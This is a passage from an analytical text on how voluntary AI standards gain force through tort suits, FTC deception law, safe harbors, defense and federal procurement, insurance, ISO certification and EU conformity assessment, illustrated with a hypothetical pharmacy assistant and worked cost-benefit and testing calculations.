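A hypothetical lawsuit shows how this might work for AI. A company called Elm sells pharmacies an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines. The assistant tells Ms. Ruiz that she can safely take a common painkiller with her blood thinner. She suffers internal bleeding that costs her $400,000 in medical bills and lost wages, and she sues Elm.

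Elm might first argue that it owed a duty only to the pharmacy that bought its product. This argument would probably fail because Elm could easily foresee that customers would rely on the answers.

The harder issue is whether Elm took reasonable care. Before trial, each side must hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery, and Elm's records show that it never tested the assistant on drug interactions. Ms. Ruiz's lawyer introduces the NIST framework as evidence and points to MEASURE 2.6, the item on showing that a system's remaining risk is tolerable. Elm replies that the framework is voluntary and prescribes no particular test for pharmacies. Both statements are true, and the jury decides how much weight to give the framework.

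Hand's test could help the jury. Suppose testing the 500 most dangerous drug combinations would have cost Elm $60,000 a year, and that without this testing about two customers a year suffer injuries like Ms. Ruiz's. The expected loss is 2 × $400,000, or $800,000 a year. Because that exceeds the cost of testing, Elm was negligent not to test, whether or not any standard mentioned it.

Now suppose Elm had followed the framework. It tested the assistant, found a dangerous error in one of every 200 answers about interactions, recorded this as within its risk tolerance and released the product. Elm can point to its testing as evidence of care. But NIST let Elm choose its own tolerance, so compliance does not show that the choice was reasonable. Ms. Ruiz's lawyer can also use the test records to prove that Elm knew about the danger.

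Ms. Ruiz must also prove that a proper test would have caught this error and that she took the painkiller because of the answer. If the jury finds her 25 percent at fault for ignoring a warning on the bottle, many states would reduce her award to $300,000.

She could also bring a claim for strict product liability. She would have to show that the product was defective or lacked an adequate warning, but not that Elm was careless. Courts have not settled whether AI software counts as a product. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in Florida, are arguing that it does. Fryc reports that most states also consider industry standards in these cases and concludes that following NIST or ISO can be "dispositive" in most of them. That seems too strong, because a jury that may consider a standard can still find the product defective, and a minority of states do not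 consider standards at all. A Pennsylvania court excluded them in *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2021), a case about a scaffold.

Compliance tends to help most against punitive damages, which a court adds to punish especially bad conduct. Following a standard suggests good faith, but not if the company knew that a serious danger remained. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a baby died when a minivan's front seat collapsed backward onto him in a crash. The seat met the federal standard, but the company had known of the danger and not warned customers. Tennessee's highest court upheld more than $13 million in punitive damages. Elm, with its record of one dangerous answer in 200, would be in a similar position.

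Lawsuits of this kind give voluntary standards some force in every state, even those with no AI law. Discovery also lets outsiders see internal records that the frontier laws mostly allow the company to keep private. But a lawsuit begins only after an injury, and only if the victim can trace it to the product. Lawsuits are therefore much better suited to a wrong answer about painkillers than to a stolen model or a near miss in a laboratory.

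### Broken promises as deception

Regulators can use deception law against a company before anyone is hurt. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

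A company that falsely claims to follow a practice can therefore be held legally responsible, even if no law required the practice. In 2020 the FTC accused the video-meeting company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which should prevent even the provider from listening in, while keeping keys that could have given it access to meetings. Zoom was not legally required to offer such encryption, but in the settlement it agreed to run a security program and have an outside assessor review it every two years.

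The FTC can enforce a specific promise more easily than a vague one. If Elm advertises that pharmacists check every answer about drug interactions, and they do not, the agency has a straightforward case. It would struggle to find anything false if Elm said only that the NIST framework guides its work.

Deception claims over frontier safety frameworks face two further difficulties. Few consumers read the frameworks, so a developer could argue that a broken commitment affected nobody's choice of chatbot. The FTC could reply that developers advertise their safety practices and that business customers do pay attention. A developer may also drop a commitment openly, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause training. Deception law generally does not require a company to keep a policy forever, so a case would be far stronger against a developer that stopped honoring a pledge but left it on its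 website.

The penalty for a first offense is usually small. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed the agency's main method of recovering customers' money. The agency usually gets an order, often lasting 20 years, that sets out what the company must do. Breaking that order can cost more than $50,000 per violation, and the penalties accumulate. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. In the earlier condition for deterrence, *F* is therefore close to zero for the first broken promise but can be very large for the second.

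The FTC can demand internal documents and testimony before it accuses a company. Investigators can then compare the company's public statements with its internal records, which Wang and colleagues could not do from public documents alone. The FTC might also argue that some conduct was unfair, which does not require a broken promise. It would have to show that a practice caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh.

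The obvious way to avoid a deception case is to promise less. Instead of hiring pharmacists to check its answers, Elm could delete the sentence from its advertisement. A rival that never made any promise would face no deception claim, even if its product were more dangerous. Deception law mostly lets a company stay silent, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. The main pressure to make promises comes from customers who will not buy without an assurance, and that pressure is weak where they cannot tell a good assurance from an empty one.

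### The argument over safe harbors

A safe harbor reverses this incentive by rewarding a company for adopting a standard. The Texas defense is one example, and some legislators want to go much further. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect AI companies from product liability suits, according to Fryc. To qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the state attorney general a data sheet describing its training data, the foreseeable risks and the results of testers' attacks on the system. A company that uses the system would need only a risk-management framework that incorporates outside standards. Other proposals would shield companies from liability if they undergo an independent audit.

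One argument for safe harbors is that they reduce uncertainty. Elm cannot know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable, and a small company in that position may abandon a useful product or ignore the risk. If the law names a standard, the company knows what to do. The data sheets would also give officials information that they would otherwise see only after an injury, if at all. Companies notice such provisions. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, a law firm's client alert on the 2024 act, listed its "strong safe harbors" among the good news.

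The problem with a safe harbor is that a company will qualify for it as cheaply as it can. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in injury claims. Thorough testing would cost $6 million and cut the claims to $1 million, so the developer tests and spends $7 million in total. If the state then grants immunity for adopting a framework that takes only $500,000 of paperwork, the developer drops the tests and saves $6.5 million. Without the tests, injuries again cost $10 million a year, and the victims bear that cost themselves.

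If the state instead required the thorough testing, the developer would still do it, at a cost of $6 million, but people injured despite the tests would bear the remaining $1 million. Supporters have to argue that this loss is worth accepting in return for more certainty for companies, or for better testing by companies that few victims would have sued.

The NIST framework is a poor basis for this kind of immunity. Its flexibility is reasonable in a guide, but in a safe harbor it would let defendants decide how much harm they may cause without paying for it. A standard such as "industry best practices" is no better if the industry's usual practice is poor, as the tugboat case showed.

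Fryc finds that most bills do not specify who decides which standards qualify. New York's S 1169 is an exception and would let the attorney general designate alternatives to NIST's framework. Without such a rule, a trade association could write a lenient framework and argue that it was "nationally recognized".

Legislators can limit the harm from safe harbors by offering companies narrower protection. Colorado's 2024 defense required the company to have found and fixed the violation, placed the burden of proof on the company and did not affect private lawsuits. In 2021, Connecticut protected companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity framework from punitive damages over data breaches, but not from having to compensate their customers. Under a similar rule for AI, Elm would still have a reason to adopt a framework, and Ms. Ruiz could still recover her medical bills.

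## Standards enforced through purchasing, contracts and insurance

A customer can make a voluntary standard binding by writing it into a contract. If the supplier breaks the standard, the customer can withhold payment, end the contract or sue, without waiting for a legislature to act or for someone to get hurt. An insurer can also enforce a standard by refusing to cover companies that don't follow it, or by charging them more.

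A contract can also make a vague standard precise. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to buy the medicine assistant made by Elm, the company in the earlier lawsuit. The NIST AI framework lets Elm choose its own risk tolerance, but the chain can set one in the contract. It can require fewer than one dangerous answer in 10,000 on a list of drug combinations, name the laboratory that will run the test, and pay nothing until Elm passes. This would work almost as well if Elm were in Shenzhen, because the chain could still withhold payment.

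### Security inspections for defense contractors

US defense contracting offers the closest precedent. NIST Special Publication 800-171 lists 110 requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. NIST cannot enforce this list, just as it cannot enforce its AI framework. But since 2017 the Department of Defense has required contractors to follow the 800-171 requirements if they handle "controlled unclassified information", meaning information that is not secret but that the government cannot make public.

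Most of the requirements are far easier to test than anything in the AI framework. One example is multifactor authentication, which keeps out an intruder who has only a stolen password. Contractors score themselves by starting from 110 and subtracting one, three or five points for most missing requirements, so a company that meets none of the requirements scores −203.

For about eight years the government largely took contractors' word that they complied, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. Auditors found serious weaknesses. In 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, selected 26 companies from a pool of 12,075 and assessed the security of nine. In 2022 it reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation. It attributed the problems to contracting officers, who had not verified compliance. These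 samples are too small to show how common violations were across the industry, but finding violations at all ten contractors suggests that they were not rare.

By the time of the 2022 audit, the Pentagon was already planning to check contractors more closely. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2020 and simplified in 2024, makes an assessment a condition of winning a contract. Companies with only basic contract information assess themselves against 15 requirements each year. Companies with controlled unclassified information must meet all 110, and many of them were supposed to hire an outside assessor, who would read their records, interview staff and test some of the safeguards. The most sensitive programs would get a government-led assessment. CSIS describes four phases:

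| Phase | Planned start | What it adds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment as a condition of award | In force |
| II | November 10, 2026 | Outside assessment for many companies with controlled information | On hold |
| III | November 2027 | Government-led assessment for the most sensitive programs | On hold |
| IV | November 2028 | All covered contracts | On hold |

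The Pentagon suspended Phase II on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due to begin. Byte Back (2026) reported that officials also told contracting staff to remove outside assessments from current solicitations and existing contracts. The Pentagon still requires self-assessments and conducts some assessments itself.

Kirsten Davies, the Department of War's chief information officer, gave two main reasons in *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026): "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses, and a shortage of assessors.

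There were too few assessors. CSIS counted 92 approved assessment organizations in late 2025, and the Pentagon had estimated that about 76,600 companies would eventually need an outside assessment. Certificates last three years, so at full scale each organization would have had to complete more than five assessments a week. Four months before the pause, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged the Pentagon in *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) to deal with outside obstacles to the program.

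The argument about cost is weaker. The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, including $31,000 for the assessor. The Small Business Administration's figure of up to $594,000 includes the cost of fixing security, which contractors with controlled information should have done years earlier. A company that faces most of that bill in 2026 has probably not been complying with its contracts, which is a reason to inspect it. Small suppliers may still need help to pay, and CSIS suggests loans and grants.

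Davies said in September that more than half of the respondents to a public consultation supported the pause, DefenseScoop reported. This is unsurprising because many respondents were companies that would have faced inspection. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security vendor's summary of reporting by Federal News Network, counts 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. Many respondents complained about software licenses, specialized systems and confusion over which information needed protection, but these costs and problems exist with or without an outside assessor.

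By late October the program's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). One option was a narrower version of Phase II, but the Pentagon had not approved it. In December a Florida assessment firm sued, arguing that the Pentagon had bypassed public rulemaking to impose the pause, as DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues reported in *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (2026). The firm has money at stake, but companies had spent years preparing for a requirement that the Pentagon dropped in a day.

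### Penalties for false assurances

A defense contractor that lies about its security takes a serious risk even if no outside assessor checks its claims. The False Claims Act, a Civil War law against cheating the government, makes a violator pay three times the government's losses, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. The government must show that the company knew its statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. The falsehood must also matter to the government's decision to pay, but the government does not have to show that a hacker got in.

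In March 2025, MORSE Corp, a Massachusetts defense contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* cites the settlement as proof that a false certification is enough to make a contractor liable. According to the Justice Department, MORSE reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired found that the real score was −142, but MORSE did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. The case began with an employee's lawsuit. The act entitles whistleblowers to a share of the money, and the employee's share was $851,000.

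MORSE's error of 246 points was extreme, but inflated scores seem to be common. GovCIO Media's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next* quotes an estimate that government assessors often find that contractors' scores are 100 to 150 points lower than reported. The estimate is anecdotal, but it fits what the inspector general found.

The earlier condition for deterrence, *p* × *F* > *S*, helps to explain why the act works better than a small fixed fine. Suppose a parts maker saves $500,000 by leaving its network insecure and falsely affirming that it complies. It then sends the Pentagon 20 invoices totaling $1 million. If a court treats the whole amount as the government's loss, the company owes $3 million plus at least $280,000 in penalties:

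*p* > 0.5 / 3.28 ≈ 15%

The company could argue that its parts worked and the real loss was smaller, which would raise the necessary probability. But the act also raises *p* by paying employees to come forward. Whistleblowers usually receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, so an employee here could earn at least $490,000. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers from retaliation but offers them no reward.

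Ramish and Prince (2026), in *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*, argue that the pause could expose contractors to more liability, because they must keep affirming their compliance with no outsider to correct them first. Their logic is sound, though as lawyers who advise contractors, they have a reason to emphasize the danger. The Justice Department has pursued False Claims Act cases over cybersecurity since 2021 through its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, and the inspector general had assisted five of its investigations by late 2023, according to JD Supra.

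Lawsuits are a poor replacement for inspections, however, because the act punishes only companies that knew they were insecure or should have checked. An inspector also finds those that sincerely but wrongly believe they are secure. The Cyber AB, which accredits the program's assessors, calls self-assessment in the defense industry a proven failure. It has a stake in outside assessment, but the audits support its claim.

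### What federal agencies require of AI suppliers

The US government also buys a great deal of AI and has begun to attach conditions to its purchases. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies manage their money and operations, issued memorandum M-25-22. It covers contracts that agencies have put out for bids since October 2025. Under these contracts, a supplier may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without explicit consent. The contracts must also protect the agency from becoming locked in to one supplier.

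The companion memorandum, M-25-21, deals with "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. It must then monitor the system and stop using it if it falls short. These duties fall on the agency, but a supplier that wants the business has to provide the information and access the agency needs to fulfill them.

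In July 2025, President Trump also ordered agencies to buy only large language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. OMB's implementing memorandum, M-26-04, directs agencies to obtain an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar documentation, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. If a supplier violates these terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

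Suppliers therefore have a duty and face a consequence for breaching it, but compliance is hard to test. Two competent reviewers could easily disagree about whether a chatbot's answer on immigration is neutral. The rules also mostly cover how a product behaves for the agency that bought it. They do not require a developer to follow its frontier safety framework or to show that its model could not help someone make a biological weapon.

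In defense, Congress has asked for something closer to a safety standard. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework has to address threats such as tampering with training data, theft of models and insiders who leak them. Congress wanted it to build on existing programs, including CMMC, and asked for a progress report by June 2026.

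The framework will bind suppliers only when the Pentagon puts it into its purchasing rules and contracts. The Pentagon made that harder by suspending CMMC's outside assessments a month after the progress report was due. If it extends only what remains of the program to AI developers, they will assess their own security, as defense contractors did before CMMC. That would be worrying for model weights, because Wang and colleagues found little public evidence that companies protect them.

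In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that government agencies use their purchasing power to require outside audits of frontier developers, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defense. An agency could then rely on one thorough audit instead of inspecting each developer itself. But the shortage of assessors could be worse than in the defense program, because far fewer people know how to audit a frontier laboratory than how to check a company's password security.

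### How card companies enforce a private standard

Private companies can enforce a standard on a similar scale. Any shop that accepts Visa or Mastercard must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), maintained by a council that five card companies founded. The standard bars shops, for example, from storing a card's three-digit security code after a payment goes through.

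A shop usually has a contract with the bank that processes its card payments, not with Visa, and the bank has a contract with Visa. If thieves steal card numbers from a shop that broke the standard, the card company charges the bank, which recovers the money from the shop. After a data breach at the shoe and clothing retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged the retailer's banks about $13.3 million, and the banks recovered the money from Genesco. A shop that keeps breaking the rules can also lose the ability to accept cards, which few shops could survive.

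Large merchants generally need an annual assessment, while most small shops fill in a questionnaire. Neither guarantees good security. Heartland, a payment processor, had passed an assessment in 2008 before hackers stole data on more than 100 million cards. Verizon's *2020 Payment Security Report* found that only 27.9 percent of the organizations it studied were fully compliant in 2019, about 15 years after the standard was introduced. Evidently, many organizations fail to comply when checks are infrequent, even if the penalties are severe.

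The card companies can do this because almost every shop needs them. No group of AI buyers has comparable leverage, but the companies that rent out computing power might. A developer that could not get enough chips because it had failed a security assessment would be in much the same position as a shop that could not take cards.

### Insurance exclusions and conditions

Insurers have so far responded to AI mainly by trying to limit what they cover. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes a business's general liability cover for injuries, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted an even broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, which applies to almost any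 actual or alleged use of AI. Insurers can choose whether to use this wording, so we can't tell from it how many customers have lost cover.

An insurance exclusion might make a company more careful, because it would have to pay for any harm itself. This works only if the company can pay. If Elm has $100,000 in the bank and no cover, Ms. Ruiz will not recover her full $400,000, and Elm's owners will lose no more than the company is worth.

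Insurance with conditions would protect both of them better. In the earlier example, testing cost Elm $60,000 a year and prevented injuries that would have cost $800,000. If Elm were insured and paid the same premium whether or not it tested, it would have little financial reason to test. An insurer that made testing a condition of coverage would save $800,000 in expected claims, so it could cut Elm's premium by far more than $60,000, and both the insurer and Elm would gain.

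Cyber insurers already use such conditions. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after the company suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated in its application that it used multifactor authentication, but Travelers found that the company used it only to protect a firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy, which left the company without cover for the attack.

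The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in 2025, is trying to create an equivalent for AI agents. It wrote a standard, AIUC-1, that covers subjects such as security, data protection and reliability. An outside auditor checks a company's controls once a year, and testers attack its agents at least every three months. A company that passes can use the certificate to obtain insurance. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced in February 2026 that it had obtained insurance this way.

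This could give the standard real force, because an insurer that pays the claims when a certified agent causes harm loses money if the audit is too lenient. A business that earns mainly from certificates or commissions has less reason to be strict. There are too few claims so far to show whether certified agents cause less harm than others.

Cyber insurance gives some reason for caution about relying on insurers to enforce AI standards. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan concluded in a 2021 study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, that cyber insurance had not yet improved companies' security as much as its supporters had hoped. Competition discouraged insurers from demanding more of customers. Insurers also lacked good data on which safeguards worked, and AI insurers have even less.

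Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, and to require frontier developers to have explicit cover for AI risks when they sell to the state. Two of the paper's many contributors work at AIUC, which would benefit. The proposal would at least make an insurer examine each developer, but private insurance is badly suited to the largest risks. Insurers survive by collecting premiums from many customers who are unlikely to suffer losses at the same time. If thousands of companies build on one model, a single flaw could cause losses at all of them at once, and no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

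### Where buyers have little power

Buyers can enforce only what they or someone they trust can check. The pharmacy chain can count Elm's wrong answers, but it cannot tell whether the developer of the underlying model rushed its tests for dangerous capabilities. It also has little reason to ask, since it would suffer almost none of the harm if a criminal misused that model.

Few buyers can refuse a dominant supplier. A pharmacy that wants a leading model usually has to accept the developer's standard terms. If it refuses, a rival pharmacy may accept them. Even the federal government has less financial leverage than its size suggests. In August 2025, OpenAI agreed to provide ChatGPT to federal agencies for a year at $1 per agency. Withholding that payment would put almost no financial pressure on the company, although a developer may care a great deal about later contracts.

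A buyer may also use its purchasing power to remove safeguards that limit how it can use AI. In early 2026, for example, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

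A company that sells nothing to demanding customers can ignore standards enforced this way. Cedar, the earlier example of a Chinese developer, gives its model away, so buyers have no payments to withhold. Dogwood doesn't sell its best model, which it keeps for its own researchers.

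## Certification and conformity assessment as a condition of sale

Customers often lack the power or knowledge to insist on a standard, but a government can bar a product from sale until its maker shows that it meets legal requirements. European law calls this procedure conformity assessment. The EU already requires it for products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and will require it for high-risk AI systems from December 2027. Some makers may assess their own products, while others need a certificate, which is a written statement from an outside body that a product or organization meets a given standard.

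AI companies also buy certificates that no law requires, such as ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. These give customers much less information about a product than they might seem to.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. A company that wants a certificate hires a certifier, usually a private firm, to examine it against the standard. The certifier may itself have accreditation, an official check on its competence and independence. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that the American audit firm Schellman had certified its AI management system. Schellman's accreditation comes from the ANSI National Accreditation Board, a nonprofit. In the EU, each country has a single national accreditation body. Certifiers can operate without accreditation, so a buyer should check who accredited the certifier before relying on a certificate.

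Accreditation bodies hold the certifiers themselves to standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifiers of all management systems, bars them from consulting on the systems they certify. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for certifying against 42001, including what auditors must know about AI and how to calculate the length of an audit. Certifiers had issued the first 42001 certificates, including Anthropic's, before these rules were final.

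Suppose a company called Fir sells software for ranking job applicants and wants a certificate. The auditor first reads Fir's AI policy, its criteria for acceptable risk and its list of controls. In a second stage, the auditor interviews staff and samples records. If Fir has 40 AI projects, the auditor might pick six and ask to see the impact assessment for each. If one is out of date, Fir can probably proceed with its application by submitting a plan to correct it. If Fir has never done an impact assessment, the certifier must withhold the certificate until Fir fixes the problem. A certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year.

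The auditor does not have to run Fir's software on any job applications. If the records show that the software misreads one application in 20, Fir can still get its certificate if its managers accepted that error rate under their own criteria. Fir also chooses which parts of the company the certificate covers, so a certificate for its Dublin office may not apply to a product its Austin staff developed. Anthropic's certificate likewise shows that an accredited firm examined how the company manages AI, not that any Claude model is safe.

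### How a European standard acquires legal force

Since the 1980s, EU legislators have often written broad safety requirements for products and left the technical details to standards bodies. They did the same in the AI Act. The European Commission asks two such bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts it. Commission officials attend the committee's meetings but do not write the text. The Commission then checks whether the finished standard accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, lists it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

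A listed standard is a harmonized standard and creates a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must presume that a system complying with the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

The Act requires, for example, that people can effectively oversee Fir's ranking software. Without a harmonized standard, Fir would have to persuade a regulator that its own approach to oversight was good enough. If Fir could show that it had followed such a standard, the regulator would have to prove that the software fell short anyway. The standard remains voluntary because Fir can still comply in another way. The presumption of conformity resembles a safe harbor but is weaker, because a regulator can rebut it and an injured person can still sue.

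ISO/IEC 42001 does not provide this presumption. The European Commission describes its goals and definitions as "not aligned" with the quality management system that the Act requires, and has requested a separate European standard. The two differ mainly in purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organization manage AI in light of its own objectives, while the Act requires a provider to have procedures for meeting specific legal duties, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A company with a 42001 certificate will have done some of the necessary work, but it cannot use the certificate to prove that it complies with the Act.

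Because a voluntary standard can have this much legal weight, it matters who writes it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott* (2016) that harmonized standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it recognized an overriding public interest in access to them. But committees of experts draft them, and large companies can most easily afford to send people to years of meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies.

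The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up a complaint about this process. The complainant had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and about the range of experts on the committee. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on November 27, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness. The committee needs people who understand how AI products work, many of whom work in industry. Publishing who took part and what they argued for would at least let outsiders see whose interests a standard reflects.

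### Which systems need an outside check

A provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system in the EU, sign a declaration that it complies, and add the CE mark found on many European products. A provider that skips these steps risks the fines described earlier. In most cases, though, the provider carries out the assessment itself:

| Type of AI | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
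|---|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, credit scoring, grading exams and most other high-risk uses | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonized standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |
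| General-purpose AI models | Nobody | No assessment required |

Fir's software belongs in the first row, so Fir would check its own management system and technical documents, then register the software in an EU database. A national authority could demand the documents later, but no outsider would have to examine them before the first sale. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who criticizes the Act for letting providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny.

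A notified body is an outside assessor that a national authority has approved and reported to the Commission. It can do much more than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. Under Annex VII of the Act, it can examine the data used to train and test a system, require further tests or run its own, and in some circumstances get access to the trained model.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, clarified that adding AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. Toy makers, for example, can generally assess their own products if they follow harmonized toy standards. A maker of a toy with a high-risk AI component could still do so, but only if it also applied harmonized standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

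Until the AI standards are complete, makers of such toys and of face-recognition systems need an outside body to assess their products. Once the standards are complete, many of these makers can do the assessment themselves. Companies therefore have a reason to want the standards finished and lenient. If the standards are lenient, the public will lose the outside inspection without getting much in exchange.

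There may also be a shortage of notified bodies. To reduce this risk, the European Parliament and Council let bodies that already assess regulated products check AI requirements too, if authorities have verified their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. According to the law's explanatory text, their temporary power lasts 18 months, which would end six months before the rules for AI in regulated products begin in August 2028. Bodies that want to do this work when the rules begin will therefore need to be approved by then.

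General-purpose models need no certificate, even if they pose systemic risk. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter on this problem from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

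### Late standards and postponed rules

The Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note updated in October 2026. In October 2025 the two bodies took emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes one measure, a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The two bodies also agreed to let drafts skip the usual final vote if they passed the previous one.

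The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. It specifies how providers of AI systems should set up a quality management system for the purposes of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it a "fundamental step towards regulatory compliance". It took effect as a harmonized standard on October 14, when the Commission listed it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

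EN 18286 covers only one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. The European Parliament's researchers found that standards for the other nine were still in development in October. Those areas include risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which have more to do with whether a product works safely. At the end of 2026, Fir can therefore earn the presumption of conformity for how it organizes its work but not for how its software performs.

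The European Parliament and Council gave the lack of standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Rules for uses such as hiring and credit moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had proposed that the rules start once the standards were ready, and by these dates at the latest. The final law fixed the dates instead, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

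The standards could well be late again. The Commission listed EN 18286 about three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it. At that pace, a standard adopted at the end of August 2027 would be listed only days before the first high-risk rules begin, leaving companies almost no time to apply it.

The EU did not strictly have to wait for the standards, because the Act's requirements are legally binding without them. The Commission can also write "common specifications", which create the same presumption of conformity, when the standards bodies fail to deliver. But without either, thousands of companies would each have had to guess what a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy" meant, and national authorities could have given them different answers. That made a delay defensible, but the delay also shows how much control over a law's timing legislators give up when they rely on private committees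 for the details.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the July changes were "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels only gained time. She thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, and a later deadline doesn't change that. Someone who thinks the Act requires too little could make a similar complaint, since the delay left applicants whom hiring software wrongly rejects without these protections for another 16 months.

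The delay also affects products that go on sale before the new dates. If Fir lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it can generally keep selling the same version without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. That gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. This incentive is probably weak for most AI software, because a product that doesn't change for several years will lose customers.

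The Commission has since tried to fix the wider problem. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed changes in October to make European standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more say. Those aims may conflict, because drafting can take longer when more people are involved.

### How much testing a certificate would need

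Even a finished standard may not specify how safe a system must be to pass. Article 9 of the Act requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be "judged to be acceptable", but sets no numerical limit. If an authority allowed Elm's medicine assistant, the product in the earlier examples, at most one dangerous answer in 1,000, a certifier would then need to know how many questions to ask it.

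If the assistant's true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, it would have a 0.999 chance of passing any one test. Its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row would be 0.999^*n*. The certifier wants a run of luck like that to happen no more than 5 percent of the time:

0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 tests without a failure would therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests is three divided by the permitted failure rate. The pharmacy chain that wanted fewer than one dangerous answer in 10,000 would need about 30,000 tests. At five minutes per answer, a pharmacist would need 2,500 hours to grade them.

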